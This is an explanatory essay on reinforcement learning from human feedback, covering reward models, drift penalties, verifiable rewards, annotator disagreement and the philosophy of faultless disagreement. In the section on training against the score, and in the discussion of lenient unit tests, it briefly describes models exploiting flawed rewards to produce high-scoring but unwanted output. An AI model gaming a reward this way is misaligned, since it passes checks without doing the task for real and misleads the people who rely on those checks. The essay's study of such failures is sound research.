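# Which human feedback in AI training can be checked and which can only be aggregated

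## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of writing. This gives the model a great deal of knowledge, but continuing a web page is a different task from answering a question helpfully and safely. RLHF is one way to train the model for that second task. People look at two answers and pick the better one, and further training makes answers like the picked ones more likely.

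Standard RLHF handles human comparisons the same way whether or not they can be checked. When someone prefers the answer with the correct boiling point of ethanol, anyone with a reference book can confirm the choice. When someone prefers the gentler of two condolence letters, a developer can only ask more people and combine their answers.

### Collecting the comparisons

Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, across a much broader range of tasks, and named the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people paid or asked to make comparisons or ratings for training. They used prompts, the texts that users send to a model, mostly from OpenAI's customers.

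The work had three steps. In the first, annotators wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. In the second, the model produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and an annotator ranked them. A comparison is a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. In the third step, the researchers trained the model against a score fitted to those comparisons, which required no new human judgements.

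*Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives the usual reason for asking annotators to compare answers rather than write more good ones, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The chapter also notes that annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but training usually keeps only which answer won. It adds that the winner is often not correct, only better than the alternative on the screen, so two wrong answers can still make a usable comparison.

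Annotators also often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. We can't tell from this figure alone whether a disagreement came from a mistake or a difference in taste, and the mix of prompts made both plausible. Nearly 46% of the prompts were requests for open-ended text such as stories, and another 11% were for brainstorming, but the set also included factual questions and extraction tasks.

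### Turning comparisons into scores

The comparisons cover only a tiny share of the answers a model might give. To extend them to new answers, developers train a reward model that scores any answer. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number instead of the next word.

The link between scores and comparisons is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$. The probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is then

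$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so one writes $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and works with the score $r_i$, which can be any number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the preferred answer's strength gives

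$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's lead, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference counts. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself.

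To fit the reward model, developers minimise a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $r_\theta$ for the score it gives, $D$ for the collection of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over them and $\log$ for the natural logarithm. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the sum if the reward model scores the annotator's choice 2 points above the alternative, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it scores the choice 2 points below. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average.

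Reward models predict annotators' choices fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models while holding out one group of annotators at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time and the training group's choices 72.4% of the time, which is about as often as two annotators agree.

The formula assumes that each answer has one strength, the same for every judge. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls this "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". If two annotators choose differently, the formula treats the difference as chance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, object that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a shared truth. When people want different things, fitting a reward model is a form of aggregation, a rule for turning several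 people's judgements into one label, score or ranking. The loss implicitly contains a voting rule, the Borda count.

### Training against the score

In the third step, the language model generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. No annotator sees these answers, so no one corrects a mistaken score before it affects training.

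Left alone, this process goes wrong in a characteristic way. The reward model is only an approximation, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything the annotators compared. Push hard enough and the language model ends up producing text that scores well and that nobody would want. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives examples of such failures: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to a wildly wrong answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

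$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

In this expression, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model would. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. With a large $\beta$, the model stays near its starting point whatever the scores are, and with a small one, it moves further to get higher scores.

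The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The penalty therefore limits how far the scores can shift the model, but it doesn't correct the scores or even distinguish good ones from bad ones.

### Rewards that come from a check

For some prompts, a developer can replace the reward model with a verification function. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, named this version of the procedure "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). A verifiable reward is a training score that comes from a check, such as a known answer or a unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the right one). In the simplest case, the score is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. *Tulu 3* used such checks for mathematics problems and for instructions that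 a program can test, and ran this stage after training on preferences.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from this kind of training, points out that a program that checks answers returns the same score every time, almost instantly and at almost no cost, whereas a learned reward model has flaws that training can exploit. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include the drift penalty, but many recipes for reasoning and for models that use software tools have dropped it. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert cites the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose recipes from K2 to K3 have no such penalty. He attributes this to verifiable rewards being much less prone to this kind of over-optimisation.

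By 2026 the two methods were used for fairly distinct tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR as the method of choice for bringing out reasoning ability, mainly in mathematics and coding, and *What Broke & Why* adds information retrieval. General helpfulness and open-ended writing are still mostly trained with learned rewards. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), open-ended writing has no comparable verifier, and models optimised without one tend to produce fluent but low-quality text. Some newer rewards combine checks and preferences by grading answers against a list of criteria. It is hard to say how much human judgement goes into the leading models, because the balance between comparisons made by people and those made by other AI models is not public.

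Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that preferences are for cases "when there is no right answer". That seems a sensible rule for choosing a method, but it oversimplifies what annotators judge, because a single response can contain one part that has a right answer and another that doesn't.

### The note about the last train

Suppose a user wants a short, friendly note telling a friend when the last train leaves. The timetable gives 23:40. Note A reads, "The last train departs at 23:40." Note B reads, "So good to see you tonight! Last train's at 23:55, so no need to rush off." Note B is warmer than Note A, but its time is wrong, and a friend who relies on it will miss the train. Five annotators compare the notes, and three prefer B.

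Write $d$ for B's score minus A's. Three comparisons favour B and two favour A, so their total loss is

$$-3\log\sigma(d) - 2\log\sigma(-d).$$

The minimum lies where the slope, $-3\,(1-\sigma(d)) + 2\,\sigma(d)$, equals zero. That gives $\sigma(d) = 3/5$, and therefore

$$d = \ln\frac{3/5}{2/5} = \ln\frac{3}{2} \approx 0.41.$$

The fitted scores put the note with the wrong time 0.41 ahead. (This supposes that the reward model is free to give these two notes whatever scores fit best. A real one has to fit thousands of other comparisons with the same parameters, so its figure would differ somewhat.)

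A lead of 0.41 is modest, like the three-to-two vote it summarises, but training can turn it into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. If A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives each half the time, the ideal solution with $\beta = 1$ produces B 60% of the time, matching the vote. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in B's favour become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives B, the answer that sends the friend to the station too late, about 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that a small gap between two answers' scores can shift a lot of probability when the pull towards high scores is strong.

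The trouble began before that, when five judgements became one number. The 0.41 combines a claim that can be checked against the timetable, that the last train leaves at 23:55, with a preference for warmth, which can't be shown to be wrong. The three annotators who chose B may not have looked at a timetable, may have looked but thought tone mattered more in a note to a friend, or may have misread it and believed B had the time right. Each explanation would produce the same three votes and the same 0.41. If 300 of 500 people chose B, the result would still be 0.41, only with more confidence.

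Developers have collected the missing information before. In the InstructGPT project, annotators also marked whether each answer contained made-up facts and whether it followed the constraints in the prompt. But the reward model's loss uses only which answer was preferred and which was rejected, so it can't include a mark for a false statement. Such an error can still affect which answer annotators choose, and whether it does depends partly on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to put helpfulness first when making training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same five people might well have split differently over the train note under the second instruction.

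Discarding the votes and keeping only the check would not be enough either. A program that compares the time in the note with the timetable correctly gives A a 1 and B a 0. But it would also give a 1 to a rude note with the right time, or to "23:40" alone, even though the user asked for something friendly. The time can be checked against the timetable, but the five annotators know something about warmth that the timetable can't provide, so a developer has to decide what to use each part of their feedback for.

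## What makes a judgement open to a public test

Anyone with a timetable can check the time in the train note, but no one can check its warmth that way. Many judgements are harder to sort, so a definition helps. A public test is a procedure, stated in advance, that shows a judgement right or wrong whoever runs it and whatever the annotator says. A judgement is checkable if a public test exists for it. That sets four conditions:

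- Someone states the procedure, and what counts as passing, before seeing the judgement.
- The result doesn't depend on the word of the annotator whose judgement is being tested.
- Other people can repeat the procedure and get the same result.
- The procedure is about the question the annotator had to answer.

A simple calculation meets all four. If an annotator prefers the answer that gives 17 × 24 as 408, anyone can do the multiplication, however confident the annotator is. A computer-checked proof works the same way on a much larger scale. In 2026 OpenAI proved that a smoothly forced fluid, initially at rest, can develop a singularity in finite time, which resolves the Navier–Stokes problem. It published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out, anyone can run that check rather than take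 the company's word for the mathematics.

Lean can't confirm that the statement it checked is the one people wanted proved. A reader commenting on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) called this the specification gap, because formal checking doesn't answer the question "did I write down the right thing?" OpenAI closed the gap by tying its result to statements C and D in the official wording of the prize problem.

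Unit tests often give everyone the same result every time but check the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a set of 500 programming problems. Engineers reviewed 138 that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the 500. Because the audit focused on problems that models tended to fail, the rate for the full set may be much lower than 59.4%. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so many correct programs failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one. Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports a later audit of a successor benchmark,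 found that some tests checked so little that incomplete fixes passed.

The train time can be publicly tested if the question is about the scheduled departure. "This joke is offensive" has no public test until someone specifies who is supposed to be offended. "I prefer the warmer note" has no public test because the main evidence for it is the annotator's own word. A moral verdict, such as "it would be wrong to help this user read a partner's messages", is partly checkable, since one can find out whether the partner consented. But two people who agree on all such facts may still disagree about the verdict, and neither can name a procedure for settling it that the other must accept.

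### Facts, tests, cost and agreement

AI researchers usually divide tasks into "verifiable" and "non-verifiable", and they tend to combine several distinctions in this one. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when one can measure its correctness against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective. A question with a true answer that nobody can find fits neither definition. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes non-verifiable answers as ones that have no reference answer, depend on human preference, can't be checked by rules, and take a lot of resources to judge. A task can have one of these four properties without the others.

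It is clearer to ask separately whether there is a fact, whether there is a test for it, whether the test takes few resources, and whether people agree.

| Judgement | Fact? | Test? | Cheap? | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two diners get different amounts for a 12% tip | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eating only bison and broccoli is good for people in general | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock | Yes, according to realists | No | No test to run | Nobody knows |
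| Fresh bread smells better than rotten fish | Disputed | No | No test to run | Almost complete |

The four conditions partly depend on each other. A test has to exist before it can be easy to run, and a test that really addresses the question can show an answer is right only if there is a right answer. But it is easy to write a procedure that returns a result even where there may be no right answer. For example, a program could rank condolence letters for gentleness by counting their exclamation marks. It would be easy to run and would give the same ranking every time, but it would not measure gentleness.

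A voting rule can produce the same illusion. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski looks at GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people labelled with emotions. Five annotators read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different sets of labels. The dataset kept only labels that at least two people had chosen, so the comment was labelled "approval", which only two of the five had picked. Anyone with the raw votes can confirm that the rule gives "approval", but not that the writer felt it. Kucharski also found that individual annotators generally matched the consensus labels badly, while a model trained on those labels predicted them better than 87% of the annotators did. He argues that such a model has, at best, learned the researchers' rule for combining votes.

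The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the best-known list of what makes a task verifiable. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He names five properties:

- Objective truth, which he defines as "everyone agrees what good solutions are".
- Speed, meaning that a check takes seconds.
- Scalability, meaning that many checks can run at once.
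- Low noise, meaning that the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward, meaning that it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Objective truth and low noise concern truth. Low noise, which the faulty unit tests lacked, is close to the condition that a test measure the thing asked about. Speed and scalability concern efficiency. Continuous reward concerns how much a model can learn from each check, which is nearer to efficiency than to truth. Wei notes that most benchmarks lack continuous reward, since each solution is either right or wrong, but that averaging over many problems makes up for this.

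Wei's definition of objective truth is the weak point, because agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. The two diners disagree about a sum that has a correct answer, and almost everyone agrees that rotten fish smells bad, which doesn't make it objectively true. Wei may mean agreement about what would count as a good solution. That is more defensible, since the diners agree on how to work out a percentage, but it describes a shared standard rather than a true answer.

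Wei's examples show that the work needed to check an answer can vary widely even when the correct answer stays the same. Checking a completed sudoku takes far less work than solving it, whereas checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, has a shorter list, quoted in Willison (2025), in which a task is verifiable if a model can start it afresh, attempt it many times and receive a reward for each attempt. These conditions allow a model to practise a task, but a task could meet them all even if the test used to reward attempts were bad.

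### When neither side is mistaken

If two diners calculate 12% of the same bill and get different amounts, at least one of them has made a mistake. But most people would say that neither is mistaken if one finds sushi delicious and the other finds it disgusting. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement* (Wright, 2021) uses these cases to introduce a problem that philosophers have argued over for two decades.

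The term "faultless disagreement" comes from Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement*. A disagreement is faultless when one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, Felicity thinks the reverse, and both know the paintings well. Kölbel doesn't hold that every dispute about taste is faultless. For example, someone who has forgotten what an actress looked like can be wrong about whether she was prettier than another actress.

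Kölbel also sets out a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. The argument doesn't depend on anything particular to painting, so it would work just as well for two annotators who disagree about which note is better.

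Kölbel rejects the view that Olivia and Felicity are only reporting their own preferences, which would mean that both speak truly and don't really disagree. He thinks a report of preference is a different claim. A man who prefers Matisse on Monday and changes his mind by Wednesday may say that his old belief "Matisse is better" was false, while "I prefer Matisse" was true at the time. He couldn't say this if the two sentences meant the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a similar objection about ethics. If "meat-eating is wrong" only reports the speaker's disapproval, then Jane, who says it, and Eric, who denies it, don't disagree, which seems implausible.

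Another response is to accept that one of them believes something false but say that both formed their beliefs properly. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends a version of this, and *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* (Schafer, 2011) argues that disagreement about taste can be faultless even if taste claims are ordinary claims of fact. Kölbel finds it puzzling that someone could be fully informed, reason flawlessly and still believe something false.

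He argues that truth is relative to a perspective, and that a person is mistaken only if they believe something untrue from their own perspective. The rules of the concepts involved require everyone to agree on the number of chairs in a room, but not on whether chocolate ice cream is delicious. Children learn this difference as they learn to talk. Wright, following the philosopher Mark Richard, objects that this doesn't make the dispute faultless for the people in it. If it is true from my perspective that sushi is delicious, then from my perspective your denial is false and you are mistaken. If I judge your claim by your perspective instead, I no longer disagree with you.

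Wright reports that most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent. He tries to save it by giving the word "false" a weaker meaning. He suggests that when I call your view false in a matter of taste, I am only saying that I disagree with it, not accusing you of a mistake.

Iacona, in *Faultless or Disagreement*, thinks no dispute is both faultless and a disagreement. He imagines two wine connoisseurs who have bought a Barolo and a Barbaresco at €100 each. One says the Barolo is better, the other says the Barbaresco is, and they soon drop the subject. Then a friend tastes the Barolo and says it is no better than his own boxed wine, which cost €0.99, and the connoisseurs argue with him at length. Iacona takes "better" to mean "I prefer it" in the first exchange, so nobody was at fault and there was no real disagreement. In the second, he takes it to mean something like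 "better for a normal person", so there was a disagreement and someone was wrong. He adds that speakers often have no definite meaning in mind, which makes a single dispute seem both faultless and a disagreement.

Iacona's account is the most useful for someone collecting comparisons, because they can act on it. When asked "Which answer is better?", one annotator may report a liking while another predicts what most readers would want, and the dataset won't show which of these each annotator did. A developer can instead ask "Which do you prefer?" or "Which would most users prefer?" Rewording won't settle every case, though. An annotator may insist that one letter really is gentler, whatever anyone prefers, and have no test to offer.

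### No test does not mean no fact

A judgement can be right or wrong even if nobody can check it. Burning a railway's records would remove the test of when a train left in 1911, but it wouldn't change when the train left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) gives the example of whether Socrates sneezed. We can't check, but it is hard to believe that he neither sneezed nor didn't.

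Some philosophers resist this. Michael Dummett argued that people learn and display the meaning of a sentence through use, and that their use responds only to conditions they can recognise. If so, nothing in how people speak could connect a sentence to a state of affairs that no one could ever detect. The argument is serious, but according to the encyclopedia entry, Dummett's view would force substantial revisions to mathematics and science. Most people would rather accept that there can be undetectable facts, such as the one about the sneeze.

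Morality is the hard case because it isn't obvious what the missing fact would be like. Moral realists hold that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) reviews the objections, two of which matter for annotation.

The older objection to moral realism is that people disagree widely about right and wrong. Disagreement alone proves little, because people also disagree about subjects that everyone accepts are factual. Realists add that many moral disputes arise from disagreement about non-moral facts, or because the parties' interests distort their judgement. Their opponents reply that some disputes would persist even if both sides had all the information, and that the best explanation is that people are expressing attitudes.

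The other objection is that claims in biology and psychology are ultimately tested by observation, and morality has no comparable test. Realists reply that all observation depends on theory. They add that scientists adjust particular findings and general principles to fit each other, and that people who reason carefully about ethics do the same. Others compare morality with mathematics, which doesn't seem to rest on observation either.

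These replies show that the lack of an observational test doesn't refute moral realism, but they don't give a developer a test to run. Two careful people can each make their principles and particular judgements consistent and still reach different verdicts, with no procedure agreed in advance to decide between them. (Mathematics often has one, which weakens the comparison.) So a moral verdict isn't checkable in the sense used here, even if realism is true. A vote among 500 annotators doesn't settle it either. The vote shows only what they think, and if realism is true, they can all be wrong.

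Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, builds a similar distinction into a measure of how reliable a model can be. He writes $R^*$ for the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves, and splits the rest in two:

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u.$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the share that further information would resolve, and $\delta_u$ is the share that depends on subjective factors with no fixed value. A task is "fully verifiable" if both are zero, "ideally verifiable" if only $\delta_r$ is nonzero, and "unverifiable" if $\delta_u$ is nonzero.

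Suppose the train note could give any of four departure times and take either of two tones, all equally likely. That is two bits of uncertainty about the time and one about the tone. If the prompt settles neither, $R^* = 0$. A timetable would settle the time, so $\delta_r = 2/3$. If no tone is fixed as the right one, $\delta_u = 1/3$, and no model can do better than $2/3$.

Whoever applies the measure must first decide which questions have a fixed value, so the measure can't be used to find out. A moral realist and an anti-realist would classify the same verdict differently and get different ceilings. Majumdar also counts a user's own style preferences as information someone could supply, so a question about tone becomes testable once it specifies whose preference counts. If "the right tone" means the tone this user likes, someone can ask the user, and $\delta_u$ falls to zero.

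### What a poll can check

Judgements about groups can also be tested. If an annotator reads a joke and says, "Most people here would find this offensive," that is a claim about a population, and it can be wrong even if the annotator is sincerely offended. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's beliefs or preferences. An annotator can supply evidence about a community by being good at judging what others think, or by being one member of a representative sample.

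To make the claim checkable, someone has to say who "people here" are, fix the wording of the question, draw a random sample and set the threshold, which for "most" is more than half. Suppose 620 of 1,000 adults drawn at random from a city say the joke offends them. The estimate is 62%, with a margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1000}} \approx 0.03,$$

or three percentage points, so the annotator was very probably right. Someone else can draw a new sample and should get a similar figure. Had the true share been 51%, a poll of this size couldn't have settled the matter, though a larger one could.

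The poll can take each respondent's word without breaking the rule against relying on the annotator's say-so, because that rule applies to the annotator whose claim is being tested. The respondents only report their own reactions, which the poll counts. They don't vouch for the claim about the city. No one can show a respondent that they were wrong to take offence or wrong not to.

Five annotators are too few to serve as this kind of poll, even if they are chosen at random. If only 40% of the city would find the joke offensive, a majority of five random residents would still call it offensive about 32% of the time. Coyne cites research showing that tiny changes in a question's wording can shift the answers substantially. He also argues that for community standards a percentage is usually a better output than a yes or no, because the developer is estimating the spread of opinion.

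Ordinary statements about taste often imply a claim of this sort. Wright describes a diner who says the sushi is delicious, finds that everyone else at the table regrets ordering it, and retreats to saying that he, at least, is enjoying it. The others' reactions count against his first statement but not his second.

A poll can settle only claims about the population polled. In some towns, a poll might confirm that most people find a wedding photograph of a mixed-race couple offensive, but that would be no reason to think the photograph deserves to cause offence.

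### Who chooses the standard

One might object that every test depends on a human choice. People wrote the timetable, decided what the unit test should cover, and defined "most" as more than half. If people choose the standard, then perhaps a checkable judgement is also a preference, one that enough people have agreed not to dispute.

A developer does choose the standard, but that choice doesn't determine which answers meet it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudolf Carnap, writing about disputes over whether things such as numbers exist, separated questions that people answer within a framework from the question of whether to adopt the framework, which he regarded as a practical decision. In the same way, a developer can decide for practical reasons to check departure times against the timetable. An annotator who then answers 23:55 when the timetable gives another time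 is wrong, and neither the annotator nor the developer can change that by voting.

Kucharski gives the example of LIBOR, an interest rate that once underpinned many financial contracts. Banks submitted estimates and a rule averaged them, so it wasn't a true market rate. The number existed only because people had set up that rule, but a trader's prediction of it could still be right or wrong to the decimal place.

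The objection still partly applies to whether the standard fits the question. On a night when engineering works stop the trains early, the timetable is still public and repeatable, but the friend can no longer use it to decide when to leave the house. Someone has to notice that the standard no longer fits, and people may disagree about whether it does. In OpenAI's later audit, a process led by AI agents judged 200 of 731 programming tasks to be broken, while experienced engineers counted 249. But people can examine a dispute like that by reading the task beside its tests and looking for the missing function name, and they can do so before anyone knows whose answer the corrected test will favour.

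## Three jobs an annotator's judgement can do

Suppose an annotator marks a joke as offensive, but the developer who will train on the label thinks the joke is harmless. Coyne argues that whether the developer should change the label depends on the annotator's job, which developers seldom specify. He calls the three possible jobs extension, evidence and authority. If the annotator's job is to extend the designers' judgement, the developer should correct the label. If it is to supply evidence, the label gives the developer a reason to doubt their own view. If the annotator has authority, the label is a decision, and the developer should train on it even if they still think the joke is harmless.

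### What each job involves

In extension, annotators answer as they think the designers would, because the designers don't have time to judge every case themselves. A designer who disagrees with a label has no reason to keep it, since it was only a guess at the designer's view.

An annotator's judgement can be evidence about a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or about a community's views. In both cases the designers could be wrong, and it would be irrational for them to ignore what the annotators tell them.

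Authority is a less familiar job for an annotator's judgement. It gives a designer a reason to act without changing what the designer believes, whereas evidence affects action by changing beliefs. For example, a driver who thinks a new speed limit is too low still has a reason to keep to it. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has this authority, but a group might if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the company consents to their authority. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

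Coyne argues that a company can give authority over itself to people it pays and instructs, as governments do when they create independent agencies and then stay at arm's length from them. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an agency usually has a law protecting it, whereas a company that dislikes its panel's decisions can usually stop convening the panel.

Another objection is that developers nearly always ask annotators about some value, such as harmfulness, and so seem to be asking for evidence. Coyne replies that many of these questions are so open, and the cases so hard, that the annotator is really making a decision. If developers simply ask which answer the annotator prefers, they need not be asking for evidence about anything.

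### Hiring, asking and combining

Coyne works out what each job implies for four choices that developers face.

| Job | Whom to hire | A suitable question | How to validate | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Does this fit company policy? | Designers' gold labels, agreement | One label |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement | Usually one label |
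| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of its views | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | A percentage |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to say this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, often a majority vote |

A bare instruction such as "evaluate whether this output is offensive" fits every row, so different annotators may do different jobs.

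How the developer combines answers matters most when annotators disagree. Say seven out of ten call the joke offensive. If the annotators are extending the designers' judgement, the three dissenting answers are noise, and the designers can settle the question by looking at the joke themselves. If the question has a factual answer, the developer can defend going with the seven by citing Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent judges tends to be right if each is more often right than wrong. If the question is what the community thinks, the developer should keep the 70% figure.

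If the ten annotators have authority, a vote of seven to three may be enough to decide. Coyne notes that majority rule can give the losers a reason to comply, particularly when there are many votes and they can expect to win some. That reason is weaker if the same three people always lose. He thinks developers may then need to give some groups extra weight, which they would have little reason to do if the annotators were only extending the designers' views.

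The job also determines whether an unrepresentative pool of annotators is a problem, and why. For extension, it isn't a problem, and we would expect the pool to resemble the designers. A pool used to learn a community's views should match the community's proportions. For learning facts about harm, Coyne thinks variety matters more than proportion, because people in a particular position can notice harms that others miss. A single wheelchair user might spot that an answer about the last train sends people to a station with no lift. For authority, representation is a matter of fairness, because it is a large part of what entitles the group to decide.

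### Why the usual quality checks can mislead

A gold label is an answer fixed in advance as correct and used to grade annotators. It works well for the train time. If the timetable gives 23:40, a developer can include that question among the tasks and stop using anyone who keeps choosing 23:55. Coyne treats gold labels as a sign of extension because designers usually supply them. But when a label records the result of a public test, it doesn't matter who wrote it down, and an annotator who contradicts it has made an error. Agreement between annotators is also useful here, though less conclusive. People who consult the same timetable should give the same time, so a disagreement suggests that someone made a mistake or that the question was unclear.

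Neither check works for tone. Suppose a developer wants to measure the public's preferences, and 60% prefer warm notes while 40% prefer plain ones. Even if the annotators are a perfect sample, two picked at random will agree only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, barely above the 50% expected if they answered at random. If the designers like warmth, make it the gold label and drop everyone who fails, the remaining annotators will always agree, and the data will show 100% support for warmth. Agreement and gold-label accuracy will both have risen, but the estimate of support for warmth will be 40 percentage points too high.

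High agreement doesn't show that a question has a right answer, either. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

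where $P$ is how often annotators agreed and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 0 at chance and 1 at full agreement.

| What the group received | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

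Kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, because one label was much more common than the other, so the observed 73.9% is only about seven percentage points above chance. Every group labelled the same posts, so the jump to 0.78 came from the guidelines, which got 20 people to apply one policy. That is a success if the job is extension, but it doesn't show that the policy classifies the right posts as hateful. Different guidelines might have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

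Röttger and colleagues say that when annotators give their own views, kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how good the data is. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns against taking low agreement as proof of poor data and recommends also reporting how widely the labels spread. But careless annotators produce low agreement too, so a developer who stops using agreement as a check on preferences still needs some way to tell annotators with minority tastes from those clicking at random.

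Hiring experts doesn't always help. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for AI in mental health, describes the disagreement among its experts as "framework-based and normative". A developer who assumed that such experts were all judging the same fact might average their scores, and the average might match none of their frameworks.

### Two projects from 2022

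Coyne reads the InstructGPT project as extension. His main evidence is Ouyang and colleagues' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Their hiring process fits that description. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room.

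But the sentence comes from a list of influences on the model that also includes the annotators' own preferences and those of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts and whose waitlist began with OpenAI employees. To save money, most comparisons had only one annotator, so that person's taste usually went into the data without anyone else's to balance it. The researchers also hired a separate group without the screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. Extension is a better description of how the researchers tried to manage their annotators than of everything the model learned.

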